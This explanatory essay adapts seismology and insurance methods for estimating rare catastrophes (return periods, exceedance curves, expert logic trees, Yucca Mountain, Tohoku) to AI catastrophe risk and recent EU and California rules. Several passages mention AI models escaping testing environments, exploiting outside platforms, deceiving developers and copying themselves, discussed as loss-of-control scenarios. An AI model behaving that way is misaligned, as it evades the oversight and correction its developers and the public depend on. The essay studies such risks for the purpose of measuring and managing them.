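# Estimating AI catastrophe risk with methods from seismology and insurance

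## Estimating the chance of something that has not happened

Catastrophe risk estimation assigns probabilities to disasters that are too rare to estimate by counting past cases. Seismologists do this for earthquakes stronger than any on record at a given site, insurers for hurricanes that could bankrupt them, and nuclear engineers for meltdowns at reactors that have never had one. Developers and regulators of general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and software agents, now face a similar problem. Governments want to know how likely such a model is to help with a mass-casualty attack or escape its developer's control, but there is no history of such catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

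### What the word "risk" covers

Many engineers use the definition of risk from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which is based on three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is defined as the whole table.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but a person in a rowboat runs a far greater risk than a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth. Disaster modellers now separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They describe hazard by how often events of each strength occur. Exposure is the people, property or systems that an event could reach, and vulnerability is how much damage they would suffer from an event of a given strength.

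A common shortcut is to multiply probability by consequence to get an expected loss per year, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives as an often-used definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A hazard that kills one person every year has the same expected loss as one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

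Any such table leaves out some scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick knew this objection from critics of a large 1975 reactor study, who worried less about the accidents it listed than about the ones nobody had thought of. They responded by adding a row for "other" scenarios and giving it a probability like the rest. We always have some evidence about that row, because any scenario that had already happened would have a row of its own. We can calculate how much this evidence is worth, starting with rates.

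### Rates, return periods and exceedance curves

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of at least one event in t years is then 1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose ground shaking of a given strength has a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years. Its yearly rate, λ, satisfies 1 − e^(−50λ) = 0.10, so λ is about 0.0021, or one in 475. The return period is one divided by the yearly rate, so engineers call this a 475-year event. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk*, a United Nations guide, warns against reading a return period as a timetable. A "100-year" flood can come this year and again next year, and a house has about a one-in-five chance of experiencing one within 25 years.

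Most hazards produce events of many sizes, so a single rate is not enough. Suppose three kinds of earthquake threaten an invented town:

| Earthquake | Yearly rate | Loss | Yearly rate of this loss or more | Return period of this loss or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.05 | $1 million | 0.0621 | 16 years |
| Moderate | 0.01 | $20 million | 0.0121 | 83 years |
| Severe | 0.0021 | $500 million | 0.0021 | 475 years |

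The fourth column adds up the rates, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against the loss gives an exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of a loss of each size or more. (For rare events, the yearly rate and the yearly chance are nearly equal.) The curve has visible steps when the table has only three rows, but looks smooth with thousands. Kaplan and Garrick called it the risk curve and insisted that the risk is the whole curve, not its average.

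The average annual loss is still useful. Multiplying each rate by its loss and adding the results gives about $1.3 million. Four-fifths of that comes from the severe earthquake, which will probably not occur in the lifetime of anyone in the town. A council that set aside $1.3 million every year would need almost four centuries to save enough for that earthquake alone.

### What a quiet record allows

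Suppose an event has not occurred in T years of observation. Under the Poisson model, the probability of seeing no events in that time is e^(−λT), which falls as the rate λ rises. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, the 95% upper limit on the rate.

The limit is weak. After ten years without an event, it is still 0.3 events a year, a rate that gives a 26% chance of at least one event in the next twelve months. Lowering the limit to the rate of the 475-year earthquake would take about 1,400 years without an event. Because 3/T is only an upper limit, the true rate could be anywhere below it, including very near zero.

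Kaplan and Garrick handled the same evidence with Bayes' theorem, which starts from a prior opinion about the rate and reweights each possible rate by how well it predicted the later observations. After ten years without an event, a rate of one every two years keeps less than 1% of its original weight, while a rate of one a century keeps 90%. A quiet decade therefore nearly rules out frequent catastrophes but provides little evidence about rare ones, so estimates for rare catastrophes depend almost entirely on the prior.

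Reactor engineers can improve on this by pooling data from many similar plants. A hundred plants that each run for ten years supply 1,000 plant-years, which lowers the ceiling to 0.003 per plant-year. But researchers estimating the risk of a worldwide AI catastrophe have only one world to observe, and capable models have existed for only a few years.

Even the 3/T limit assumes stationarity, meaning that the rate of events stays constant over the period studied. If the rate changes, ten years without an event limit only the sum of the ten yearly rates, which must be about 3 or less. Spread evenly, that is 0.3 a year. But if the rate doubled every year, most of the sum would fall in the last few years. The tenth year could have had a rate of 1.5, and the eleventh could have a rate of 3, ten times what the simple formula allows. The early years would provide almost no evidence about the current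 rate, because an event was unlikely then anyway.

AI fits the second picture better than the first. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe striking advances within a single year and expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. Better defences could have the opposite effect. Either way, the number of years without a catastrophe when models were weaker is poor evidence about the models of 2027.

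### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

An estimate can be uncertain because outcomes vary by chance (aleatory uncertainty) or because the estimator lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Study can reduce only the second kind. Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows the coin perfectly can give only odds for the next toss, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses depends on whether the coin is fair, which a person can find out.

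A single probability of disaster can hide uncertainty about the underlying rate. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of a disaster next year at about 5%. One is sure that the rate is 0.05 disasters a year. The other thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate is 0.1 and a 50% chance that the disaster is impossible. Over 50 years, the first adviser's view implies a 92% chance of at least one disaster, while the second's implies only 50%. They would also give different advice today, because the second would recommend spending a good deal on research to find out which case is true.

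For this reason Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single exceedance curve with a family of curves, each marked with a level of confidence. A reader can then say with 90% confidence, for instance, that losses above a given size occur no more often than a stated rate. Seismologists produce such families with logic trees, branching diagrams that weight rival models.

Most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from lack of knowledge. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute this to missing historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the way developers build them. Developers fit billions of parameters to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint they could use to predict a model's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues expect the lack of knowledge to last as long as developers build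 models this way. This is a reason to give wide ranges instead of exact figures. PreventionWeb gives the example of a flood model that estimates 388,123 people affected when its data may support only an order of magnitude.

### Substitutes for a record

When an event has never happened, analysts can estimate its chance in four ways. They can extrapolate from smaller events, which works if the large ones come from the same process. If they can list the causes of an accident, they can estimate its chance from those causes, as reactor engineers do with fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to component faults). They can simulate disasters that are physically possible but that nobody has seen, and use the resulting event set, a long list of simulated events with a yearly rate for each, in place of a historical record. Or they can ask experts, whose accuracy someone then has to test.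 In practice the methods depend on one another. For example, a simulation needs rates, which come from expert judgment when data run out.

### The AI scenarios

Three kinds of AI catastrophe recur in this literature, and some have less evidence than others. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Attackers existed before AI, so the relevant quantity is uplift, the amount AI adds to the risk they already posed. Ordinary cybercrime provides a rough baseline for measuring uplift, but there is much less of a baseline for large biological attacks.

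The second is correlated failure. When thousands of firms run on the same few models, one fault can hit all of them at once, and losses that are modest for each firm add up. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is none to extrapolate from, but small events that look related have now occurred. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. It is not yet known whether such escapes relate to a catastrophe as tremors relate to an earthquake.

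### Who is asking for estimates

The most explicit demand comes from the European Union. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign the Code promise to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The safety chapter, also available separately as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires them to report the results to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They must also justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been.

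A company can satisfy that requirement with much less than the exceedance curve its wording suggests. The Code accepts either a range of percentages set against a range of damages in euros or a single word such as "moderate". It also doesn't define the state of the art, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art is. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found providers' biological risk evaluations hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

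The Code remains voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties behind it for general-purpose models. It can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

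California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A billion-dollar outage caused by an ordinary fault in a widely used model would apparently fall outside the definition.

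SB 53 defines how large a loss counts as a catastrophe, which corresponds to a point on the loss axis of the exceedance curve. It does not set a limit on the yearly chance of such a loss or require developers to state that chance.

The law also requires developers to report few of the small events from which an analyst might extrapolate. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds involve actual harm, and the fourth covers only a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. These definitions probably explain much of the gap that Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (September 2026).

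SB 53 was still California's main law on frontier models in November 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a litigation task force at the US Justice Department is targeting California's AI laws. On 18 November the governor released recommendations that would widen incident reporting, make independent testing mandatory and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not yet enacted them.

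## Seismic hazard analysis at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The United States designated it to store its most radioactive waste underground, so planners had to consider earthquakes far rarer than any in the historical record. They commissioned the most complex earthquake hazard study of its time. When analysts extended the study to the rarest earthquakes, the results included shaking that most qualified seismologists regard as physically impossible. Geologists then spent years checking these results against physical evidence from the mountain.

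### From faults to an exceedance curve

The study's method comes from *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (Cornell, 1968). Seismologists at the time often gave engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking at a site. Cornell objected that a designer cannot tell from one number how quickly the risk falls as the design gets stronger. He showed how to calculate the whole curve of shaking against return period.

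*Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker 2015) divides the method into five steps. First, the analyst maps the sources of earthquakes, which are either known faults or, where no faults are visible, areas in which an earthquake could start anywhere. In the second and third steps, the analyst estimates how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude and how far from the site they are likely to be. Fourth, a ground-motion model fitted to recordings of past earthquakes predicts the shaking at the site for a given magnitude and distance. Finally, the analyst combines these results into an exceedance curve.

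For the magnitudes, analysts usually rely on the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

N(m) is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude m or more. The constant a sets the overall rate of earthquakes, and b sets how quickly the rate falls as magnitude rises. Baker gives a typical b of about 1, which means earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

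Suppose a source produces earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more at a rate of 0.1 a year. If the slope b is 1, it produces earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more at 0.1 × 10^(−2) = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. Lowering b to 0.8 multiplies that rate by about 2.5, to 0.1 × 10^(−1.6) ≈ 0.0025 a year, or about once in 400 years.

Small earthquakes help to estimate that slope precisely. The standard error of b is roughly b/√N, where N is now the number of earthquakes in the catalogue. Our source would take 250 years to produce 25 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, and these would give b as 1 ± 0.2, too rough to tell 1 from 0.8. But if the law holds down to magnitude 3, the same source produces ten earthquakes a year of at least that size, and instruments can record 25 of them in two and a half years.

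All this assumes that the line stays straight. Cornell warned that there were too few data on the largest magnitudes to support this or any other assumption. Modern versions of the law also end the line at a maximum magnitude, because a finite fault cannot produce an arbitrarily large earthquake.

Ground-motion models are uncertain in a different way, because recordings scatter widely around the prediction. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, sites between 1 and 3 km from the fault recorded accelerations from 0.15 g to more than 1 g for one-second vibrations, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Modellers describe this scatter with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has no upper limit. Cornell's original equations omitted the scatter and treated the shaking as fixed for a given magnitude and distance. Later analysts added it, and it mattered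 a great deal at Yucca Mountain.

In modern notation, the formula that combines the pieces is:

λ(y) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(Y > y | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

Here λ(y) is the yearly rate at which the shaking Y at the site exceeds a level y. The sum runs over the sources i, and νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes on source i above some minimum magnitude. The functions fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) are the probability densities of those earthquakes' magnitudes and distances. The ground-motion model gives P(Y > y | m, r), the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than y.

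With only one source at a fixed distance, the integral reduces to a short sum. The table uses the source above, with invented chances of shaking stronger than 0.3 g:

| Magnitude | Chance of exceeding 0.3 g | Yearly rate if b = 1 | Rate × chance | Yearly rate if b = 0.8 | Rate × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.5% | 0.090 | 0.00045 | 0.084 | 0.00042 |
| 6 to 7 | 10% | 0.009 | 0.00090 | 0.0133 | 0.00133 |
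| 7 or more | 50% | 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.00251 | 0.00126 |
| Total | | 0.1 | 0.00185 | 0.1 | 0.00301 |

Shaking at the site therefore exceeds 0.3 g about once in 540 years if b = 1, and once in 330 years if b = 0.8. Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking gives the rest of the exceedance curve.

One of Cornell's examples was a site in Turkey, 40 km from a 650 km fault system, with an earthquake catalogue covering 1,953 years. He had to use California's relationship between magnitude, distance and shaking. His formula puts the 100-year intensity at about 6.4 on the twelve-point Mercalli scale and the 200-year intensity at about 7.1, so designing for an extra 0.7 of intensity halves the risk. The calculation assumes earthquakes occur at a constant average rate. Cornell noted that a rate that changes over time needs only a minor change to the equations, but the analyst must still supply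 the future rate.

### Rival models and expert panels

An analyst who cannot tell whether b is 1 or 0.8 can include both values in a logic tree. Each uncertain choice is a fork in the tree, each branch has a weight, and each path from trunk to tip is a complete model with its own exceedance curve. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) Training Manual* (Johnson and Pagani, 2021) describes building such trees for both the earthquake sources and the ground motion. If b = 1 has a weight of 0.6 and b = 0.8 has a weight of 0.4, the mean rate of exceeding 0.3 g in the example is 0.0023 a year.

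For rare events, the mean can be misleading. Suppose models with 80% of the weight give a yearly rate of one in 100 million, and a model with the other 20% gives one in a million. The median is one in 100 million, but the mean is about one in five million, which is about 20 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the model with 20% of the weight.

American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s. The US Geological Survey (USGS) had advised that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, where many nuclear plants stand. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on estimating the hazard for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from 1981 to 1989, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published its own hazard study for the utilities in 1989.

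The two studies ranked the plants in much the same order, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher. A National Research Council panel later said the mean curves differed by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer, which suggests that a few high estimates raised Livermore's means.

Livermore first explained that the groups' results differed because they had used different minimum magnitudes and ground-motion models, and because only Livermore had corrected for local soil. This did not explain why competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Researchers there later traced the problem to how the organisers had questioned their experts. Once the researchers allowed for that, the results differed only by small factors.

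The dispute led the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members included Cornell. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that many of the main pitfalls are procedural rather than technical. The report's sponsors added that rigidly giving every expert equal weight can let one outlier drive the final result.

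The SSHAC procedure has four levels. At Level 1, usually a single analyst reviews the literature and estimates the range of informed opinion. At Level 4, the most demanding, the organisers recruit a panel of evaluators. At workshops, other scientists argue for their own models and the evaluators question them. Each evaluator then builds a logic tree meant to represent the views of the whole informed community, including those the evaluator doesn't share. Hazard analysts show the evaluators which of their choices affect the hazard estimate, and the evaluators can revise those choices. A facilitator combines the trees, normally with equal weights, while a separate panel reviews the process.

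The procedure aims to capture the "center, body, and range" of the views that the informed community would hold if it had done the study itself, and the committee did not expect the experts to agree. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues found in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) that after twelve years of use there was still no agreed way to measure whether a study had achieved this. Unlike some other methods, the procedure does not score experts on questions with known answers. The NRC has since changed the target from the community's views to the range of "technically defensible interpretations". Under its 2018 guidance, the NRC's most complete account of the procedure, every study needs checking when new data or models appear.

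### One chance in 100 million

The Yucca Mountain study, finished in 1998, was the first to use Level 4. Six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources, and seven experts assessed the ground motion. Most of the discussion at first concerned shaking with a yearly chance of one in 10,000. The repository's safety case went much further. A one-in-10,000 chance over a 10,000-year lifetime works out at one in 100 million a year, so the analysts extended the curves to that level. The results appear in a USGS report by Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*:

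| Yearly chance of exceedance | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

No instrument has recorded shaking near the level in the bottom row. A search of more than 100,000 recordings found only two with peak velocities above 2 m/s. Both were from the Chi-Chi earthquake, and the higher peak was 3.2 m/s.

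Estimating the shaking that occurs once in 100 million years does not require a record that long, which a mountain about 10 million years old could not provide. The estimate multiplies two less extreme numbers, the rate of large earthquakes and the fraction of them that shake the site that strongly. The nearby faults produce a large earthquake every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so the once-in-100-million-year shaking is roughly the level that one in 1,000 of those earthquakes would reach. Worldwide recordings provide some evidence about how strong that shaking is.

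The problem came from the upper end of the ground-motion distributions. A log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so the estimated shaking keeps rising as the probability falls. Some of the 1998 models also assumed more scatter than others, which made their probabilities fall more slowly as shaking increased. At very low probabilities, these models dominated the mean, like the minority model in the example above.

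Cutting off the distribution at two or three standard deviations would have removed the embarrassing numbers. Hanks and colleagues rejected this because they knew of no analysis that justified it. Recorded peak velocities followed the log-normal curve to at least three standard deviations. Any cut-off had to be based on physics, and in 2003 the Department of Energy formed a committee to look for one.

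### Evidence from the mountain

Rock can transmit only so much stress before it breaks. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, simulated an earthquake close to the worst that the main local fault could produce. They chose the rupture speed that focused the most shaking on the repository. In the simulation, the fault released nearly all its stress and slipped 15 metres, more than twice the largest slip known from any earthquake of that type.

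Even this event produced a peak horizontal velocity of only 4.3 m/s if the rock behaved elastically, and 3.6 m/s if it could yield. The 1998 curve reached about 11 m/s at the same depth, after a correction for the overlying rock. The simulated peak vertical velocity was higher than the horizontal, at 5.8 m/s without yielding and 4.3 m/s with it.

These limits are estimates. More extreme assumptions about friction would raise the elastic figures by a third, while three-dimensional versions of the calculation gave velocities about 0.6 times as high. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, found that the peak velocity also depends on the shape of the fault at depth and the strength of the shallow rock.

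Besides physical limits on ground motion, the committee looked for evidence of whether extreme shaking had occurred at Yucca Mountain in the past. Underground explosions at the neighbouring nuclear test site had produced peak velocities of 5 to 10 m/s, comparable to the extreme values in the 1998 study. They shattered nearby cliffs and threw down boulders about five metres across. One explosion cut a ridge back by 2 to 4 metres, as much as ordinary erosion removes from Yucca Mountain's cliffs in 200,000 to 400,000 years. The slopes below Yucca Mountain have fewer boulders than ordinary erosion alone should have left, so Hanks and colleagues concluded that no comparable shaking had occurred there for at least 250,000 years.

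The rock around the planned tunnels provides a much longer record, because it contains cavities formed by gas as volcanic ash cooled almost 13 million years ago. Engineers used large samples to work out how much shaking would crack the rock between the cavities, and they found no such damage. Hanks and colleagues judged it unlikely that the rock had ever experienced shaking of 1 to 2 m/s or more.

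Precariously balanced rocks gave the strictest test of the estimates for moderate shaking. Geologists have found about 100 on the mountain's west face, and engineers modelled nine individual rocks and stacks in detail. The engineers applied 16 simulated ground motions corresponding to a yearly chance of one in 100,000, and 13 of the motions toppled most or all of the nine.

The researchers used standing rocks to limit the hazard by lowering the 1998 mean curve until a given rock would have had a 5% chance of surviving to the present. This is the same reasoning as the 3/T limit for a quiet record, with a rock in place of a human observer. For a boulder named Matt Cubed, which they took to have been precarious for 50,000 to 70,000 years, they had to lower the curve by a factor of 21 to 30. The 1998 curve therefore implied that earthquakes would topple such a boulder about once every 800 years.

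The weak point in this evidence is the dating of the rocks. Erosion makes a rock less stable over time, so a boulder that is precarious today may have been stable during an ancient earthquake. The desert varnish on the rocks suggests a minimum age of only 15,000 years. If the rocks became precarious that recently, they do not contradict the 1998 curve. Hanks and colleagues thought older ages were more likely, and models in which a rock gradually became less stable led to much the same conclusion.

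The combined evidence indicated that the 1998 mean curve was too high even at yearly chances between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, far from the extreme tail. This was partly because newer ground-motion models, fitted to more recordings, predicted weaker typical shaking. The SSHAC procedure could not have detected the error, because it represented what experts believed in 1998, and only outside evidence could show that they were wrong.

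### Small AI incidents as small earthquakes

A similar extrapolation for AI would estimate the rate of rare large incidents from frequent small ones, which would first require a measure of size. Magnitude describes the earthquake itself, so it doesn't depend on whether the earthquake strikes a city or an empty desert. Collections of AI incidents mostly record harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, includes events because they caused harm or nearly did. The amount of harm depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as on what the AI system did, and the entries have no common scale comparable to magnitude.

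The difference matters most for loss of control. If a model escapes a test environment but damages nothing, the incident scores zero on a scale of losses, although we may learn more from it than from a costly billing error. Researchers could instead count the safeguards a model got past or the hours it ran before someone stopped it. Neither measure has an established counterpart to the Gutenberg–Richter law.

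Missing small events would also bias the slope. Suppose the true rates are ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more and 0.1 of magnitude 5 or more, but the catalogue misses so many small earthquakes that it records only five a year of magnitude 3 or more. An analyst who draws a line through the two recorded rates gets b = 0.85 instead of 1, which doubles the estimated rate of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Seismologists know roughly when their networks became sensitive enough to detect every earthquake above a given size. For AI, the count depends on what journalists notice and what developers disclose, so a rise in recorded incidents may partly reflect better reporting.

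Cyber losses are easier to measure. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, found that the chance of a data breach exposing more than V personal records falls roughly as V^(−0.7). Earthquakes follow a similar pattern. Each step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy and, with b = 1, a tenth as many earthquakes, so the rate falls roughly as energy^(−0.67). With any exponent between −1 and 0, the largest event tends to dominate the total, and the theoretical average is infinite unless event size has an upper limit.

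But other curves fit breach data too. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) described the sizes of US breaches with a log-normal distribution. The choice of curve matters little within the range of the data, but a lot beyond it. Suppose a log-normal curve matches the 0.7 power law at the sizes exceeded by one breach in ten and one in 100. At the size that one breach in 10,000 exceeds under the power law, only about one in 200,000 does under the log-normal.

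Breaches are also an imperfect guide to AI risk. These studies cover a period before today's models existed, and they count exposed records, which are a poor measure of damage to a power grid or hospital.

### What extreme value theory needs

Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate without choosing one distribution for all the data. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold u follow approximately the generalised Pareto distribution:

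P(X − u > x | X > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

X is the size of an event, σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a power law, and ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, like that of earthquake magnitudes under the Gutenberg–Richter law. A negative ξ means that sizes have an upper limit. Cornell noticed that his equations produced two of the standard distributions from a related result about yearly maxima. He derived them from his assumptions about earthquakes rather than from the general theorem, so he could trace each part of the curve to a physical assumption.

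The theorem removes the need to know the full distribution, but analysts still have to estimate the shape of the tail, ξ, from data. With k events above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so fifty events and an estimate of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.21. If ξ is 0.3, about one standard error below the estimate, one in 1,000 of these events exceeds the threshold by more than 23σ. If ξ is 0.7, about one standard error above, that figure is 178σ, nearly eight times as large. An analyst with fifty serious AI incidents, all measured on one scale, would face at least this much uncertainty.

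The events must also come from one distribution, or from one that changes in a way the analyst can model. Pooling incidents from several generations of models mixes systems with different abilities, but using only the latest generation leaves very few events. Incidents may also be dependent. If one fault in a widely used model produces 40 of the 50 incidents, the sample contains far less information than 50 independent events would.

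### Whether large failures work like small ones

These statistics cannot show that large events have the same cause as small ones, but seismologists have tested this directly. The stress released on the fault varies a good deal from one earthquake to the next but shows no trend with size. In 1996, however, two researchers reported that a closely related quantity rose tenfold between magnitudes 4 and 7. A later team analysed more than 200 earthquakes with a more direct method and found no such trend. Hanks and colleagues agreed with the later team but did not consider the matter proved. Ground-motion models work across magnitudes in large part because this stress has no trend with size.

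Whether small and large AI failures share a mechanism probably depends on the scenario. In some cybercrime they plausibly do, because an attacker who automates a fraud can repeat the same steps against ten victims or ten million. A biological attack, by contrast, requires a series of difficult steps, and an attempt that fails early may leave no small outbreak to count. A record of minor attempts would then be of little use for estimating how often someone completes every step.

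The risk of losing control is also hard to estimate from recent escapes from test environments. Those escapes are known because people noticed them and could still respond, while a catastrophe would require detection or correction to fail. Counting escapes can help estimate how often models get out, but the chance that people then cannot stop them is a separate quantity, which may change as models become more capable. Even if one escape in 100 led to lasting loss of control, there would be a 61% chance that 50 escapes were all contained.

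Controlled experiments could show how AI intrusions grow, much as the nuclear explosions in Nevada showed what extreme shaking does to a cliff. Researchers can give a model access to an isolated network, weaken the defences and observe how a small intrusion grows. If the same weaknesses and behaviours drive both small and large intrusions, extrapolating from one to the other becomes more credible. The experiments would still not supply a yearly rate, just as the explosions did not show how often earthquakes produce such shaking.

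### An upper limit for AI

The limit at Yucca Mountain was useful because it came from the strength of rock, independently of the earthquake catalogue, and fell well below the highest values on the curve. The obvious limits for AI, such as the world's population or total wealth, are too high to help. Limits for narrower scenarios are more useful. A data breach cannot expose more records than the affected systems hold, and an outage cannot directly stop more firms than depend on the failed service. A model that copies itself can run only on computers with enough memory and processing power.

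Unlike rock strength, which will hardly change over the life of a repository, these limits can change substantially. Firms can adopt a model within months, and more efficient software can let the same model run on cheaper hardware. An analyst would have to recalculate the limit regularly and include indirect effects, such as losses at firms whose suppliers have stopped work. Setting the limit too low is dangerous because the curve then excludes events that can happen, as Japan's hazard maps did before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

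People can also create limits. A developer could cap the computing power an automated agent may use, and a hospital could keep a backup system that does not depend on the same model. These measures lower the largest possible loss only if they work during the accident. Unlike a physical limit, a spending cap does not bound the loss if the model can raise it.

Even a sound upper limit does little to constrain estimates for smaller catastrophes. California's threshold of $1 billion in damage, for example, is far below any plausible limit on the damage from a worldwide cyberattack. At Yucca Mountain, the balanced rocks, not the maximum earthquake, constrained estimates of moderate shaking.

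The nearest AI equivalent of a balanced rock might be a deliberately vulnerable computer that researchers connect to the internet and monitor. If 100 such machines each ran for a year without an intrusion of a given kind, the 3/T rule would put the rate below 0.03 per machine-year, assuming attacks on them were independent. The result would cover only attackers who look for such machines and only the models available that year. The researchers would also have to detect every intrusion, which is harder than seeing that a boulder has fallen.

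## The Tohoku earthquake and the testing of hazard models

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake broke the plate boundary off Tohoku, the northeastern part of Japan's main island. The tsunami overtopped 10-metre sea walls, left more than 19,000 people dead or missing, and crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government's hazard map from the year before had rated the area safer than several other parts of the country. Seismologists have argued since about whether the mapmakers chose a bad input or the whole method is unsound. The harder problem underlying that argument is how to check a claim that something has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

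### What the mapmakers ruled out

The mapmakers combined earthquake rates with predicted shaking, much as the analysts did at Yucca Mountain. They divided the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath Japan, into segments and expected the largest earthquake on each to have a magnitude between 7 and 8. They assumed that neighbouring segments would not break together, but the 2011 earthquake broke five. It released about 150 times the energy of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that they had thought 99% likely within 30 years, according to *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012). The map had put the chance of damaging shaking at less than 0.1% in 30 years, or less than once in 30,000 years on average, but such shaking occurred within two years.

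The limit on magnitude had some scientific support. In 1980 two researchers compared the largest known earthquakes at the world's subduction zones, where one plate sinks beneath another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where a young plate was sinking fast, and the Japan Trench did not meet both conditions. But recordings good enough to measure such earthquakes go back only to about 1950. Off Sumatra, giant earthquakes occur roughly 500 years apart. At that rate, a plate boundary has an 89% chance of producing none in 60 years, so most of the dangerous boundaries would have looked harmless.

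Small earthquakes would not have revealed the error either. If a source follows the Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1 and produces an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more once a century, it produces one of magnitude 9 or more once in 1,000 years. Only one in 100 of its earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more reaches magnitude 9. A model with a maximum magnitude of 8 can therefore fit almost all of the catalogue while omitting most of the danger from the forecast.

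By 2011 there was other evidence that the mapmakers had not yet used. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had a magnitude of 9.3 on a boundary where the 1980 rule allowed at most about 8, and the rule's pattern disappeared once researchers added newer data. Geologists had described deposits from a huge tsunami that struck Tohoku in 869. Satellite positioning showed that the plates at Tohoku were storing more strain than they would if they mostly slid past each other without earthquakes.

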